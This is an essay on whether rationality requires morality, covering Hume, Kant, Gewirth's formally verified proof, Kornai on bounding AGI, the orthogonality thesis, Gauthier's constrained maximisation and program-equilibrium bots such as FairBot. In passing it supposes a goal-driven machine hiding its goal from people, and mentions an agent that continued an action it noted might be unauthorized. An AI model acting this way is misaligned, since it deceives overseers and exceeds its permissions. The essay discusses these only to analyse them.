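David Hume thought that reason discovers facts and works out how to achieve an agent's ends, while the ends themselves come from its desires. On his view, someone who wants to ruin a neighbour and plans it well may be cruel but has not reasoned badly. He also held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and that moral judgements rest on sentiment. Expected utility theory is close to Hume's account of reason because it requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent.

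Immanuel Kant thought reason requires a rational agent to act morally. A rational agent acts on principles, which Kant called maxims, and reason sets a test that each maxim has to pass. Someone who acts on a maxim that fails the test contradicts herself because she wills two things that cannot go together, even if her beliefs are consistent. If Kant was right, an agent could satisfy every axiom of decision theory and still be irrational because it acted wrongly.

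Kant claims that an agent should act morally whatever its ends are. Hume can agree that an agent should act morally when that serves its ends, so showing that it does would not settle which of them is right.

### Testing a false promise

The best-known version of Kant's test is the formula of universal law, under which an agent may act only on a maxim that she could at the same time will everyone to act on. One of Kant's examples is a man who needs money and promises to repay a loan, knowing that he can't.

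*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), which describes software for applying the test, splits a maxim into a circumstance, an act and a goal. The borrower's maxim is that when he is short of money, he will falsely promise to repay a loan, so that he can get some easy cash. The test then goes as follows:

1. Imagine that everyone who is short of money makes such promises, and that everyone knows this.
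2. Work out what would happen to the act in that world. Lenders would stop believing people who promised to repay. Kant expected them to laugh at such promises.
3. Ask whether the act would still achieve the goal. It would not, because a false promise gets money only from someone who believes it.
4. Conclude that the borrower cannot will both that his promise should get him the money and that everyone should act as he does. He must not act on the maxim.

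The borrower's maxim fails the test because his plan works only if most other people keep the rule he is breaking, not because a world without trust would be unpleasant.

A calculation of expected utility uses different numbers. Suppose that the loan is worth 10 to the borrower, that the trouble after he defaults will cost him 4, and that the lender will believe him with a probability of 0.8. Lying has an expected utility of 0.8 × (10 − 4) = 4.8. Telling the truth gets him nothing, so it has an expected utility of 0. In the world that Kant asks him to imagine, the probability that the lender believes him is 0, and lying gets him nothing either. But the borrower does not live in that world, and his lie will not create it. (A formal model called *homo moralis* gives some weight to both calculations.)

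A borrower who lies to get money can accept everything Kant says about an imaginary world where everyone lies, and reply that he never willed everyone to lie. Kantians answer that to act for a reason is to treat it as a good reason for anyone in the same position, so he has willed it whether he admits it or not. A follower of Hume will deny this, because the borrower's reason was that he wanted the money, and he need not think that wanting money permits others to deceive him.

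The test's result also depends on how one describes the maxim. If the borrower's maxim is to make a false promise when his name is Jones and the date is 3 May, everyone could act on it without damaging trust in promises. Kantians reply that the maxim has to be the principle he really acts on, and that his name and the date have nothing to do with why he lies. This seems right, but it means a machine needs an accurate account of an agent's reasons before it can apply the test.

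*Automated Kantian Ethics* adds the formula of universal law to its logic as an axiom, so its software can apply the formula as a moral test but does not show that reason requires anyone to pass it. An agent that does not accept the axiom could run the same software and treat the result only as information about what Kant's theory requires.

### Gewirth's argument

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from the fact that agents act for purposes, which no agent can deny. He argued that every agent must accept what he called the Principle of Generic Consistency or contradict herself. This principle requires her to act in accord with other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as her own.

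His full argument takes up more than 300 pages. The main steps, each of which the agent is supposed to accept from her own point of view, are these:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, at least in the sense that I value it enough to pursue it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
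6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so other agents with purposes have it too.
7. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth used "freedom" to mean both controlling what one does at the moment and keeping the long-term ability to do so. A prisoner can still decide when to stand up but has lost most of the long-term kind. Gewirth thought an agent needs both kinds whether she wants to write a symphony or rob a bank, so his argument does not have to assume that she has any particular goal or any moral beliefs.

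Most of the debate over Gewirth's argument concerns the step from needing freedom and well-being to having a right to them. Suppose a snake has bitten two hikers who have one dose of antivenom, and each needs it to go on doing anything at all. Each can think "I must have that dose" and fight for it without thinking that the other is wrong to reach for it. A hiker's need gives her a reason to take the dose, but a right to it is supposed to give the *other* hiker a reason to hold back. An amoralist, who doesn't believe in rights, could likewise defend her freedom by any means that works, without claiming that anyone who attacks it does wrong.

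Gewirth replied that she cannot consistently say this. If she denies that others ought to leave her freedom alone, she must accept that they may take it away. That contradicts her own view that she must have her freedom in order to pursue anything she values. He added that he has not brought morality in too early, because the "ought" at this stage is prudential, meaning that it rests only on the agent's own needs.

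The reply depends on what "may" means. A chess player who wants to win must protect her king, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone. She doesn't endorse the attack either. She doesn't think her needs determine what he should do. The amoralist can likewise guard her freedom while denying that any rule forbids or permits interference with it.

If the "ought" is prudential, Gewirth's later steps also become harder to justify. To be consistent, the amoralist has to grant that your needs support your claim to freedom exactly as hers support her own. But she can grant that without seeing any reason to respect your freedom, because your needs are not among her reasons. To derive a duty to respect it, Gewirth needs an "ought" that applies to everyone, which the amoralist never accepted.

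### What the computer checked

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, translated the argument into formal logic and checked it with Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by explicit rules). They first proved a weak version of the conclusion, that every agent must say "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". In April 2019 they added a stronger version, that every agent must say that all agents have this right.

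The formal version of Gewirth's argument combines a logic of obligation with the philosopher David Kaplan's theory of words such as "I". The sentence "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, even though it is not a necessary truth that a particular person is in a particular place. Gewirth's steps are meant to hold in a similar way for whichever agent is thinking them through.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) report in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* that an ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. Another program found a situation in which all their assumptions would be true, so the assumptions do not contradict one another. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wanted to show that a computer can handle an ethical theory this complex without first reducing it to something trivial, and did not set out to defend Gewirth.

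The proof needed several assumptions that Gewirth had not stated, or had stated differently:

- Being an agent with purposes is essential to whoever is one. It follows that anyone who is an agent from her own perspective is an agent from everyone else's.
- If something is possible, and an agent regards it as good simply by understanding what it is, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. This replaces the familiar principle that "ought" implies "can".
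- Someone interferes with a state of affairs if, and only if, that state of affairs is not possible in the circumstances.

They also assumed that an agent's freedom and well-being are possible but not guaranteed, because their logic does not allow obligations to do what is impossible or unavoidable.

These assumptions allow the disputed step in the proof. My freedom is a necessary good for me, so it ought to be the case that I have it. It therefore ought to be possible for me to have it, so it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a right as an obligation that nobody interfere, so I have a right to my freedom.

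An amoralist will object to the assumption that takes her from "good" to "ought". *Theory GewirthArgument*, the annotated text of the proof, describes it as the weakest premise found that would make the argument work, and presents the obligation as instrumental. But the formal language always specifies the agent for whom something is good, and never specifies an agent for "ought". For example, a chess player ought to protect her king in the sense that she has reason to. The formula would turn this into a state of affairs that ought to exist, from which duties for her opponent can follow. Critics had already objected to this step when Gewirth made it in English.

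The assumption about interference also has the odd implication that if an avalanche traps a skier, some individual has interfered with her. Gewirth's defenders could probably fix this with a more careful definition.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which sets this work in a larger framework, reports that automated provers helped to "reveal and fix some (minor) issues" in the argument. The premise about goodness seems more than minor, since it supplies much of what the critics thought was missing. The formalisation shows that Gewirth's conclusion follows from a consistent set of premises. An agent that rejects one of them does not contradict itself, so the proof does not show that reason alone requires morality.

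### Could the argument restrain a machine?

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, had hoped for more from a formal proof. He argues that machines with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to be at least as autonomous and rational as human beings, would be agents in Gewirth's sense, so Gewirth's argument would compel them to respect human freedom and well-being if it were first shown to be conclusive.

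Kornai looks for a mathematical guarantee because he doesn't trust physical ones. He estimates that keeping the danger from such machines acceptably low would require no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, whereas physicists know most physical constants to only nine or ten digits. Mathematics can set limits on a machine without predicting its behavior in detail. No machine, however clever and whatever its utility function, can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. Kornai wants ethics to limit machines in the same way.

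The limit would require machines to refrain from destroying people's freedom and well-being, but not to promote human values, so he does not expect it to make them benevolent.

Gewirth's argument would first have to be proved in a formal system, preferably without further axioms, since Gewirth claimed to derive his principle from agency alone. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have since proved it formally, but with extra axioms. It would also have to be proved that no stronger system of reasoning could do without Gewirth's conclusion. Kornai hopes that machines that rejected the principle would then be at a disadvantage against machines that accepted it. Nobody has proved such a theorem, and Kornai describes his remarks on it as speculative.

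The comparison with geometry has a serious flaw. Nobody can square the circle, even by being unreasonable, but people violate one another's rights every day. If Gewirth's argument succeeded, it would show that a machine could not harm people without contradicting itself, but it could still harm them. Kornai concedes that agents live with contradictions all the time, and quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's observation that someone willing to be called irrational can "skip away happily" with his old belief. Kornai answers that more rational machines would restrain less rational ones, and that machines would find it useful to remain open to argument. The first claim assumes that the more rational machines would also be more powerful and would act on what they had proved.

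A machine might also accept the principle but deny that it covers human beings. People have often justified cruelty by declaring their victims less than human. Kornai suggests that engineers could build in an ability to recognise agents, or that someone might prove that a rational agent should treat doubtful cases as agents. In the formal proof, anyone who is an agent from one perspective is an agent from every perspective, but a machine would still need a way to identify agents.

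Kornai also sets a low standard for the freedom that Gewirth requires of an agent. He thinks a machine has this freedom if it satisfies the technical definition of nondeterministic computation, in which a program can leave open which of several steps comes next. But leaving the next step open does not make the choice the machine's own, just as random sampling does not make a language model's choice its own.

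Some philosophers dislike the idea that reason alone requires a rational agent to act morally. Kornai quotes E. J. Bond, who complained in 1980 that Gewirth turns wickedness into intellectual incompetence, and Kai Nielsen, who wrote in 1984 that the thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the task is to find out where. Kornai accepts Bond's description and welcomes it, because intelligent machines would then be less wicked. Nielsen's remark is not an argument, but the formal proof has made it much easier to look for the error he thought must be there.

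### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known claim on Hume's side of the debate about machines is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making paperclips.

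The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong goal of being stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's theory of motivation supports the thesis. If beliefs alone never motivate anyone, a machine could learn everything there is to know about ethics without becoming any kinder. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume's theory. Even if some moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a very intelligent machine might never acquire them, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. Its design might also be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

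Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality", which some philosophers use for something more demanding. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says the man could have these strange preferences and still plan as intelligently as anyone else. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence in this sense, so it is compatible with Kant's view that immoral agents are irrational.

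A machine's false promise helps distinguish three claims that people often confuse. Suppose a company's purchasing program could get a delivery by promising a payment it knows the company will not make.

Even if, as some claim, a rational program would recognise that the promise is wrong, it might not care. Confidence tricksters usually know that fraud is wrong, and some could explain why, but they commit it anyway.

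A stronger claim is that recognising the wrong would give the program at least some motivation not to make the promise. It might still make the promise, depending on what else it wants. One agent in the Hugging Face attack noted that it might be unauthorized but carried on, so any motivation this thought gave it was too weak to stop it.

Kant and Gewirth also claim that the program would be irrational if it were not moved. This claim is about how to judge the program, not what it will do. It could be true of a program that makes the promise without hesitation, just as a smoker who wants above all to live long can be irrational to go on smoking. It could also be false of a program that never lies, if engineers had simply given it a strong preference for honesty.

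Kornai's plan requires that rational agents be motivated to act morally, but a successful proof of Gewirth's principle would at best show that acting immorally is irrational. Bostrom's thesis conflicts only with the idea that enough intelligence *guarantees* moral motivation. He explicitly allows that there may be moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand and be moved by. This is compatible with his thesis because an agent could be excellent at planning but lack whatever else full rationality requires.

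Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to a common use of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. People combine this thesis with the premise that machines may become superintelligent and escape human control, and conclude that superintelligent machines threaten human existence. Müller and Cannon argue that this inference is invalid because the premise about superintelligence requires general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence. A machine able to outwit humanity would have to be able to step back from a problem and look at it more widely, and they doubt that such a machine would be unable to step back from its own goals.

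Müller and Cannon may well be right that an artificial agent could examine its goals, but it would not have to change them as a result. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them. A machine that wanted paperclips could read all of moral philosophy, understand why people think paperclips trivial, and conclude that it should hide its goal from them. Müller and Cannon would need an idea of reason closer to Kant's, in which some goals fail a test that any reasoner must accept, to show that reflection would lead the machine to better goals.

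The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in 2017 that a superintelligent machine with complicated goals would probably have to learn them, and that this would involve reasoning about which goals fit together. He argued that the machine would also see that there is no sharp boundary between one agent's goals and another's. For example, a person's plans for next year depend on a future self who differs from her in many ways, and she takes that self's aims into account. A machine that reasoned like this might come to take other agents' aims into account as well. The argument doesn't cover machines with simple goals, and a machine could notice that the boundary is blurred without caring about other agents' goals, just as people often see that their distinction between relatives and strangers is vague but still favour their relatives.

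Even if Bostrom is right about what is possible, his thesis gives little indication of what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim that hostile machines are possible and then reasoning as though they had shown them to be probable. Engineers do not pick goals at random, and language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong. Experiments are needed to find out how often such training produces a machine with good motives. The orthogonality thesis implies only that intelligence by itself does not ensure good motives.

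### Can a machine be programmed to be good and still be free?

Kant held that a moral agent must do what morality requires because morality requires it, and must be autonomous, which literally means giving the law to oneself. Someone who returns a lost wallet only because a camera is recording does the right thing but meets neither condition. These conditions create a problem for engineers who want to build a machine that is certain to behave well.

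In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that a machine programmed always to act ethically could not be a moral agent in Kant's sense. White quotes his argument at length in *Autonomous Reboot* and tries to answer it. Tonkens says Kantian agents are rational and free, and that their freedom includes being able to act immorally. Researchers in machine ethics want a robot that always acts ethically, but if its programmed rules determine everything it does, it has no free will. A military robot that has to fire whenever it receives a proper order could not refuse, so it would not be obeying out of duty.

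Tonkens adds that building a free machine would also be wrong. Kant forbids treating rational beings merely as means, and people want moral machines to serve human purposes. A Kantian machine that worked this out would have to regard its own existence as "morally abhorrent". Its builder would also be a hypocrite, since she would be asking it to follow rules that forbade her to build it.

White replies that Tonkens's idea of autonomy leaves too much out. An autonomous agent in Kant's sense acts as both lawmaker and subject in the "kingdom of ends", an ideal community whose members all treat one another as ends. White sees nothing in this that excludes a machine. If people built one in good conscience and left it free to pursue moral ends for itself, they would not be treating it merely as a means, and it would have no reason to be disgusted by its origin.

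He goes further by drawing on Laszlo Versenyi, who argued in 1974 that it does not matter what kind of body a moral agent has. Versenyi thought that if people were able to create moral robots, Kant's principles might require them to do so, because declining would neglect one of their natural gifts. But the same reasoning would also suggest that people have a duty to have far more children than they do, which few Kantians believe.

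White's reply to the charge of treating machines as means is more convincing. Parents often have mixed motives for having a child, such as wanting company or help on a farm, but they do not wrong the child if they go on to respect her as a person. Similarly, how people treat the machine once it exists matters most. A company that built a free and rational machine and then sold its labour would still face Tonkens' objection.

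White largely agrees with Tonkens that freedom conflicts with guaranteed good behaviour, and gives up the guarantee. Versenyi had already conceded that nobody could make a free machine perfectly safe by prescribing its behaviour, since the designers would need almost unlimited knowledge of what helps and harms people in every situation. He proposed making robots that matched humans in every morally relevant respect, which would presumably make them about as reliable as humans.

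Kant's own theory suggests that autonomy and guaranteed moral behavior conflict less than they seem to. He described a "holy will", such as God's, which always acts as reason requires because it has no contrary inclinations, and he did not think this made it unfree. So the fact that a machine never lies does not show that it lacks autonomy. It would be autonomous in Kant's sense if it refused to lie because it saw for itself why lying is wrong, but not if a separate filter deleted its false sentences. However, an engineer who needs a guarantee today can build the filter.

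## Can it pay a self-interested agent to bind itself to moral rules?

Thomas Hobbes did not trust people to keep their agreements unless a ruler was strong enough to punish anyone who broke them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that rational people could manage without the ruler. Kant and Gewirth had claimed that an immoral agent contradicts itself. Gauthier argued instead that, whatever their goals, even agents with no interest in one another's welfare would do best by their own standards if they became agents that keep fair bargains.

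In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting than by cooperating. But if other players can tell what sort of agent they face, an agent that defects whenever it benefits from it will find few partners. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent should choose a disposition, meaning a settled way of making choices, and then act on it.

He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the option that is best for itself. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit it more, and defects against everyone else.

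People often keep agreements simply because they expect to meet again. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another hundreds of times. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's previous move. But a straightforward maximiser could play Tit for Tat too. In a round that both players know to be the last, a straightforward maximiser defects, while a constrained maximiser still cooperates with another constrained maximiser. Gauthier therefore needed an argument that works for a single encounter.

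### When constraint pays

In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel (2020) describes Gauthier as setting two arguments against each other. The one Gauthier rejects treats other people's behaviour as fixed. If some of them are going to cooperate anyway, a straightforward maximiser gets 5 from each, while a constrained maximiser gets only 3. Gauthier replies that people cooperate only with agents they trust, so their behaviour is not fixed.

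How much this matters depends on three numbers:

- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one takes it for a cooperator and is exploited.

With the standard payoffs, a constrained maximiser gets 3 when it meets and recognises one of its own kind, 0 when a cheat fools it, and 1 otherwise. A straightforward maximiser gets 5 when it fools a constrained one and 1 otherwise. Their expected payoffs are:

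Constrained: *r*(3*p* + 1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

Straightforward: *r*(5*q* + 1 − *q*) + (1 − *r*) × 1 = 1 + 4*rq*

The first is larger when 2*rp* is more than 4*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by 2*rq* gives the condition under which constraint pays:

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*)

| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | Constraint pays if *p*/*q* is above |
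|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.06 |

If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. A constrained maximiser then gets 1 + 2*r* and a straightforward one gets 1, so the constrained maximiser does better as long as there is anyone to cooperate with. If nobody can tell the two kinds apart and constrained maximisers trust everyone, *p* and *q* are both 1, and the constrained maximiser never does better.

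Human beings are in between, or "translucent", since people can often but not always predict what others will do. Suppose that half the population is constrained and *p* is 0.8. If *q* is 0.3, constrained maximisers get 1.65 and straightforward ones get 1.6. If *q* rises to 0.4, constrained maximisers get 1.6 and straightforward ones get 1.8. A slight decline in people's ability to spot cheats can therefore make cheating the better policy, so Gauthier's conclusion depends on facts about psychology as well as the logic of choice.

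Whether constraint is the better choice also depends on what everyone else has chosen. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, it is better only when more than a fifth of the population is already constrained. Below that share, each newcomer does better by cheating, and a population of cheats will stay that way. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refines Gauthier's model by adding cases in which one cooperator accidentally exploits another. He also objects that the argument may apply only to a single agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are rational too, they are also choosing their dispositions, and the newcomer cannot treat *r* as given.

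### Would a rational agent keep the bargain?

Hume imagined two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. One could help his neighbour today, and the neighbour could help him tomorrow. But by then the neighbour's corn would be harvested, and he would gain nothing by returning the favour. The first farmer foresees this and stays at home, and both lose their harvests. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, letting the players move one after the other does not remove the dilemma.

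If the neighbour had been a constrained maximiser, and the first farmer had known it, both harvests would have been saved. Gauthier's critics accept this but ask why the neighbour should return the help the next day. His good character has already earned him the first farmer's help, and a day's work in the other man's field will bring him nothing he wants.

Gauthier answered that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to adopt. On the orthodox view, by contrast, an intention is rational only if the act it leads to will itself be best for the agent. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how the two views differ. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You will have the money before it is time to drink, so on the orthodox view you will then have no reason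 to drink. Since you know this tonight, you cannot form the intention. On Gauthier's view, drinking the toxin is rational because the intention was worth having.

Edward McClennen defended something close to Gauthier's position, which he called resolute choice. In his terms, a sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want later and rules out any plan it would abandon, as Hume's first farmer does. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out unless something unforeseen happens. Two resolute farmers bring in both harvests and get 3 each, while two sophisticated ones get 1 each. The sophisticated farmers could pay a lawyer to hold deposits until the work was done, but if that cost them 0.5 each, they would still get only 2.5. McClennen argued that a theory of rationality should not condemn agents who do better, by their own preferences, than those who obey it.

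This shows that being resolute would be useful. It is less clear that this usefulness gives the neighbour a reason to work on the second morning, when the only choice left is between a day's work and a day's rest. An orthodox theorist can say that resolute agents are irrational in a way that happens to benefit them, as someone known for a bad temper may benefit because nobody dares to cheat him.

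An engineer can avoid the question of motive by writing a program that returns favours and cannot revise its own code. But it is doubtful whether such a program is a rational agent in the decision theorist's sense. If it would prefer to rest but returns the favour anyway, it is not maximising expected utility. If it prefers to keep its word, the payoffs were described wrongly and it was never in a prisoner's dilemma. The rational choice was perhaps the engineer's, since she selected the program for its results.

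Gauthier later gave up the idea of constrained maximisation. By 2013 he thought that agents who cooperate when everyone can do better that way are doing what is rational, rather than holding back from it. This view departs much further from decision theory than constrained maximisation does.

### The advantage of seeming trustworthy

A cheat that could pass for a constrained maximiser would do better than a real one. If it fooled constrained maximisers as often as they recognise each other, it would get 1 + 4*rp*, while they would get at most 1 + 2*rp*. It would still do better if it succeeded only a little more than half as often, because exploiting someone yields 4 more than mutual defection, while cooperating yields 2 more. Gauthier's argument therefore gives agents a reason to develop a good character only if they cannot fake one.

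The game theorist Ken Binmore uses the term "transparent disposition fallacy" for the belief that people can reliably reveal their strategic dispositions. One version holds that involuntary facial expressions, such as blushing, reveal these dispositions. Binmore notes that Charles Darwin considered this idea at length and rejected it for much the same reasons as game theorists.

A defender of Gauthier can reply that keeping up a pretence takes effort and that people gossip about those who let them down. Gossip does harm cheats, but only because they have to deal with people again. That is an ordinary selfish reason to keep promises, and it doesn't explain why an agent should keep one in a single encounter. The effort of pretending is a better reply, at least for people, who may find it easier to be honest than to remember their lies. A program could pretend with almost no effort.

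### Danielson's moral robots

The philosopher Peter Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), tested Gauthier's idea by building the agents as short Prolog programs that could examine one another before playing. They met in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma and other games. Like Gauthier, Danielson thought that success in repeated games showed nothing about morality. According to *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994), Danielson considered Tit for Tat merely a mechanism of selfishness.

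The main contestants were these:

- The unconditional cooperator cooperates with everyone and tests nothing.
- The unconditional defector defects against everyone and tests nothing either.
- The conditional cooperator, Danielson's version of Gauthier's constrained maximiser, asks whether the other player would cooperate if it cooperated. If so it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.
- The reciprocal cooperator asks the same question and a further one, which is whether the other player would *defect* if it defected. It cooperates only if the answer to both is yes.

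A program can find out what another program would do by running it. When two conditional cooperators try this on each other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever makes a move. Philosophers call this the coherence problem. A similar difficulty arises when a program that copies its opponent meets one that does the opposite of its opponent, since no pair of moves satisfies both. Danielson constructed approximate versions of the conditional and reciprocal cooperators that cooperate with copies of themselves, although they still cannot deal with every opponent. Paul Viminitz, who questioned this solution in 1996, summarized the joint message of Gauthier and Danielson as the claim that nice guys finish first, though not necessarily the nicest ones.

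The next table gives each program's payoff against each kind of opponent, using the standard payoffs and the behaviour that the Stanford Encyclopedia reports.

| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Unconditional defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
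| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Both programs that cooperate conditionally beat the defector, as Gauthier would have hoped. But the reciprocal cooperator wins, and its whole lead comes from the 2 extra units it takes from the unconditional cooperator. Without that opponent, the two conditional programs would tie at 7.

### Is the winner a moral agent?

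Philipps illustrates the difference with two merchants. A conditionally cooperative merchant always sells at a fair price. A reciprocally cooperative one sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain, and overcharges those who trust him. Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster", and Danielson used that phrase, with a question mark, as a chapter title.

Danielson replied that the monster is rational, and also argued that a society is better off with reciprocal cooperators, because unconditional cooperators allow defectors to prosper. In a population of 50% unconditional cooperators, 10% unconditional defectors and 40% conditional cooperators, where everyone is equally likely to meet anyone, the defectors do best. They average 3.0, against 2.8 for the conditional cooperators and 2.7 for the unconditional ones. If more successful types become more common, the defectors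 will spread. If reciprocal cooperators take the place of the conditional ones, they average 3.8 and the defectors still get 3.0, but the unconditional cooperators get only 1.5 and start to die out. Once they are gone, the defectors have nobody left to exploit.

Philipps compares harming trusting agents, which Danielson defends, to killing all the rabbits in a field so that the foxes will starve. Philipps then applies the rule to people, for example by getting rid of asylum-seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack, and concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. The comparison is fair, because Danielson's defence is that a society without cheats justifies the harm. A conditional cooperator could reach the same goal less cruelly by teaching trusting agents to defend themselves.

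But even the conditional cooperator's willingness to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator is hard to explain in Gauthier's terms. It gives up 2 units each time and gets nothing in return, since its opponent would have cooperated anyway. Gauthier's agents are supposed to accept a constraint because it makes others willing to deal with them, but that reason does not apply when the other agent deals with everyone. If Gauthier is right that exploiting an unconditional cooperator is monstrous, he needs a reason that does not come from the agent's own advantage.

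The game of Chicken poses a further problem, because in it an agent can gain by binding itself to a threat. Philipps describes two Dutch farmers behind a dike that needs strengthening before a storm. If neither works, both lose everything, for a payoff of 0 each. If both work, each gets 3. If only one works, the dike holds, but he gets only 1 because of his lost time, while the idle one gets 5. A farmer who is visibly committed to staying in bed leaves his neighbour with a choice between 1 and 0, so the neighbour works. Philipps observes that the successful strategy in Chicken is to be tough with the soft and soft with the tough, which he calls being a bully. The ability to commit oneself in public is therefore useful to both moral agents and bullies, depending on the game.

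Danielson's later views were more modest. In his encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality*, he says that he had expected in his early work that ethics could produce cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists consider impossible, and that Binmore and the philosopher Brian Skyrms had since lowered expectations. Theorists now usually look for stable patterns of behaviour in repeated games. There are infinitely many such patterns, and theorists ask which of them a society will settle on. Danielson (2002) acknowledges in *Competition among cooperators* that many different reciprocal strategies survive evolutionary pressure. Evolution therefore does not pick out one of them as the moral one.

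### Agents that read each other's code

Binmore's objection about faces does not apply to programs whose code is open to inspection. In 1987 he himself imagined machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before a game, but he still thought it irrational for them to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In 1988 J. V. Howard described a program that compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects.

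The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz made this into a general theory in 2004. Each player submits a program, and the programs read each other before they move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of Howard's program are a program equilibrium, because each player gets 3, and a player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1. The players are ordinary self-interested maximisers, yet their programs cooperate in a single round.

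Howard's program is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding one irrelevant comment to the code is enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore studied programs that examine what the opponent will do and ignore how its code is written. The simplest is FairBot:

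```
FairBot(opponent):
    search every proof up to length N
    if one proves that opponent(FairBot) = cooperate:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its system of proof does not prove falsehoods. What happens when two FairBots meet is less obvious. Each is waiting for a proof about the other, so it seems that they might equally well both defect. A result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter. The theorem says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. The argument then goes as follows:

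1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If there were a proof of P, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
3. The system can establish step 2 by examining FairBot's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof, and they both cooperate.

The search has to allow for long enough proofs, but the two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use different axioms. FairBot is in effect a conditional cooperator that solves the coherence problem, because it searches for proofs about its opponent instead of running it.

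Other programs do simulate the opponent. Caspar Oesterheld's version, published in 2019, cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 0.05, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but the chain ends after about 20 levels on average, always with cooperation, which each level above then copies. The program also sometimes cooperates with a defector, which lowers its expected payoff against one from 1 to 0.95. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs of this kind can also cooperate with those that rely on proof.

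Barasz and colleagues object that FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally. They prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it exploits unconditional cooperators, like the moral monster described earlier.

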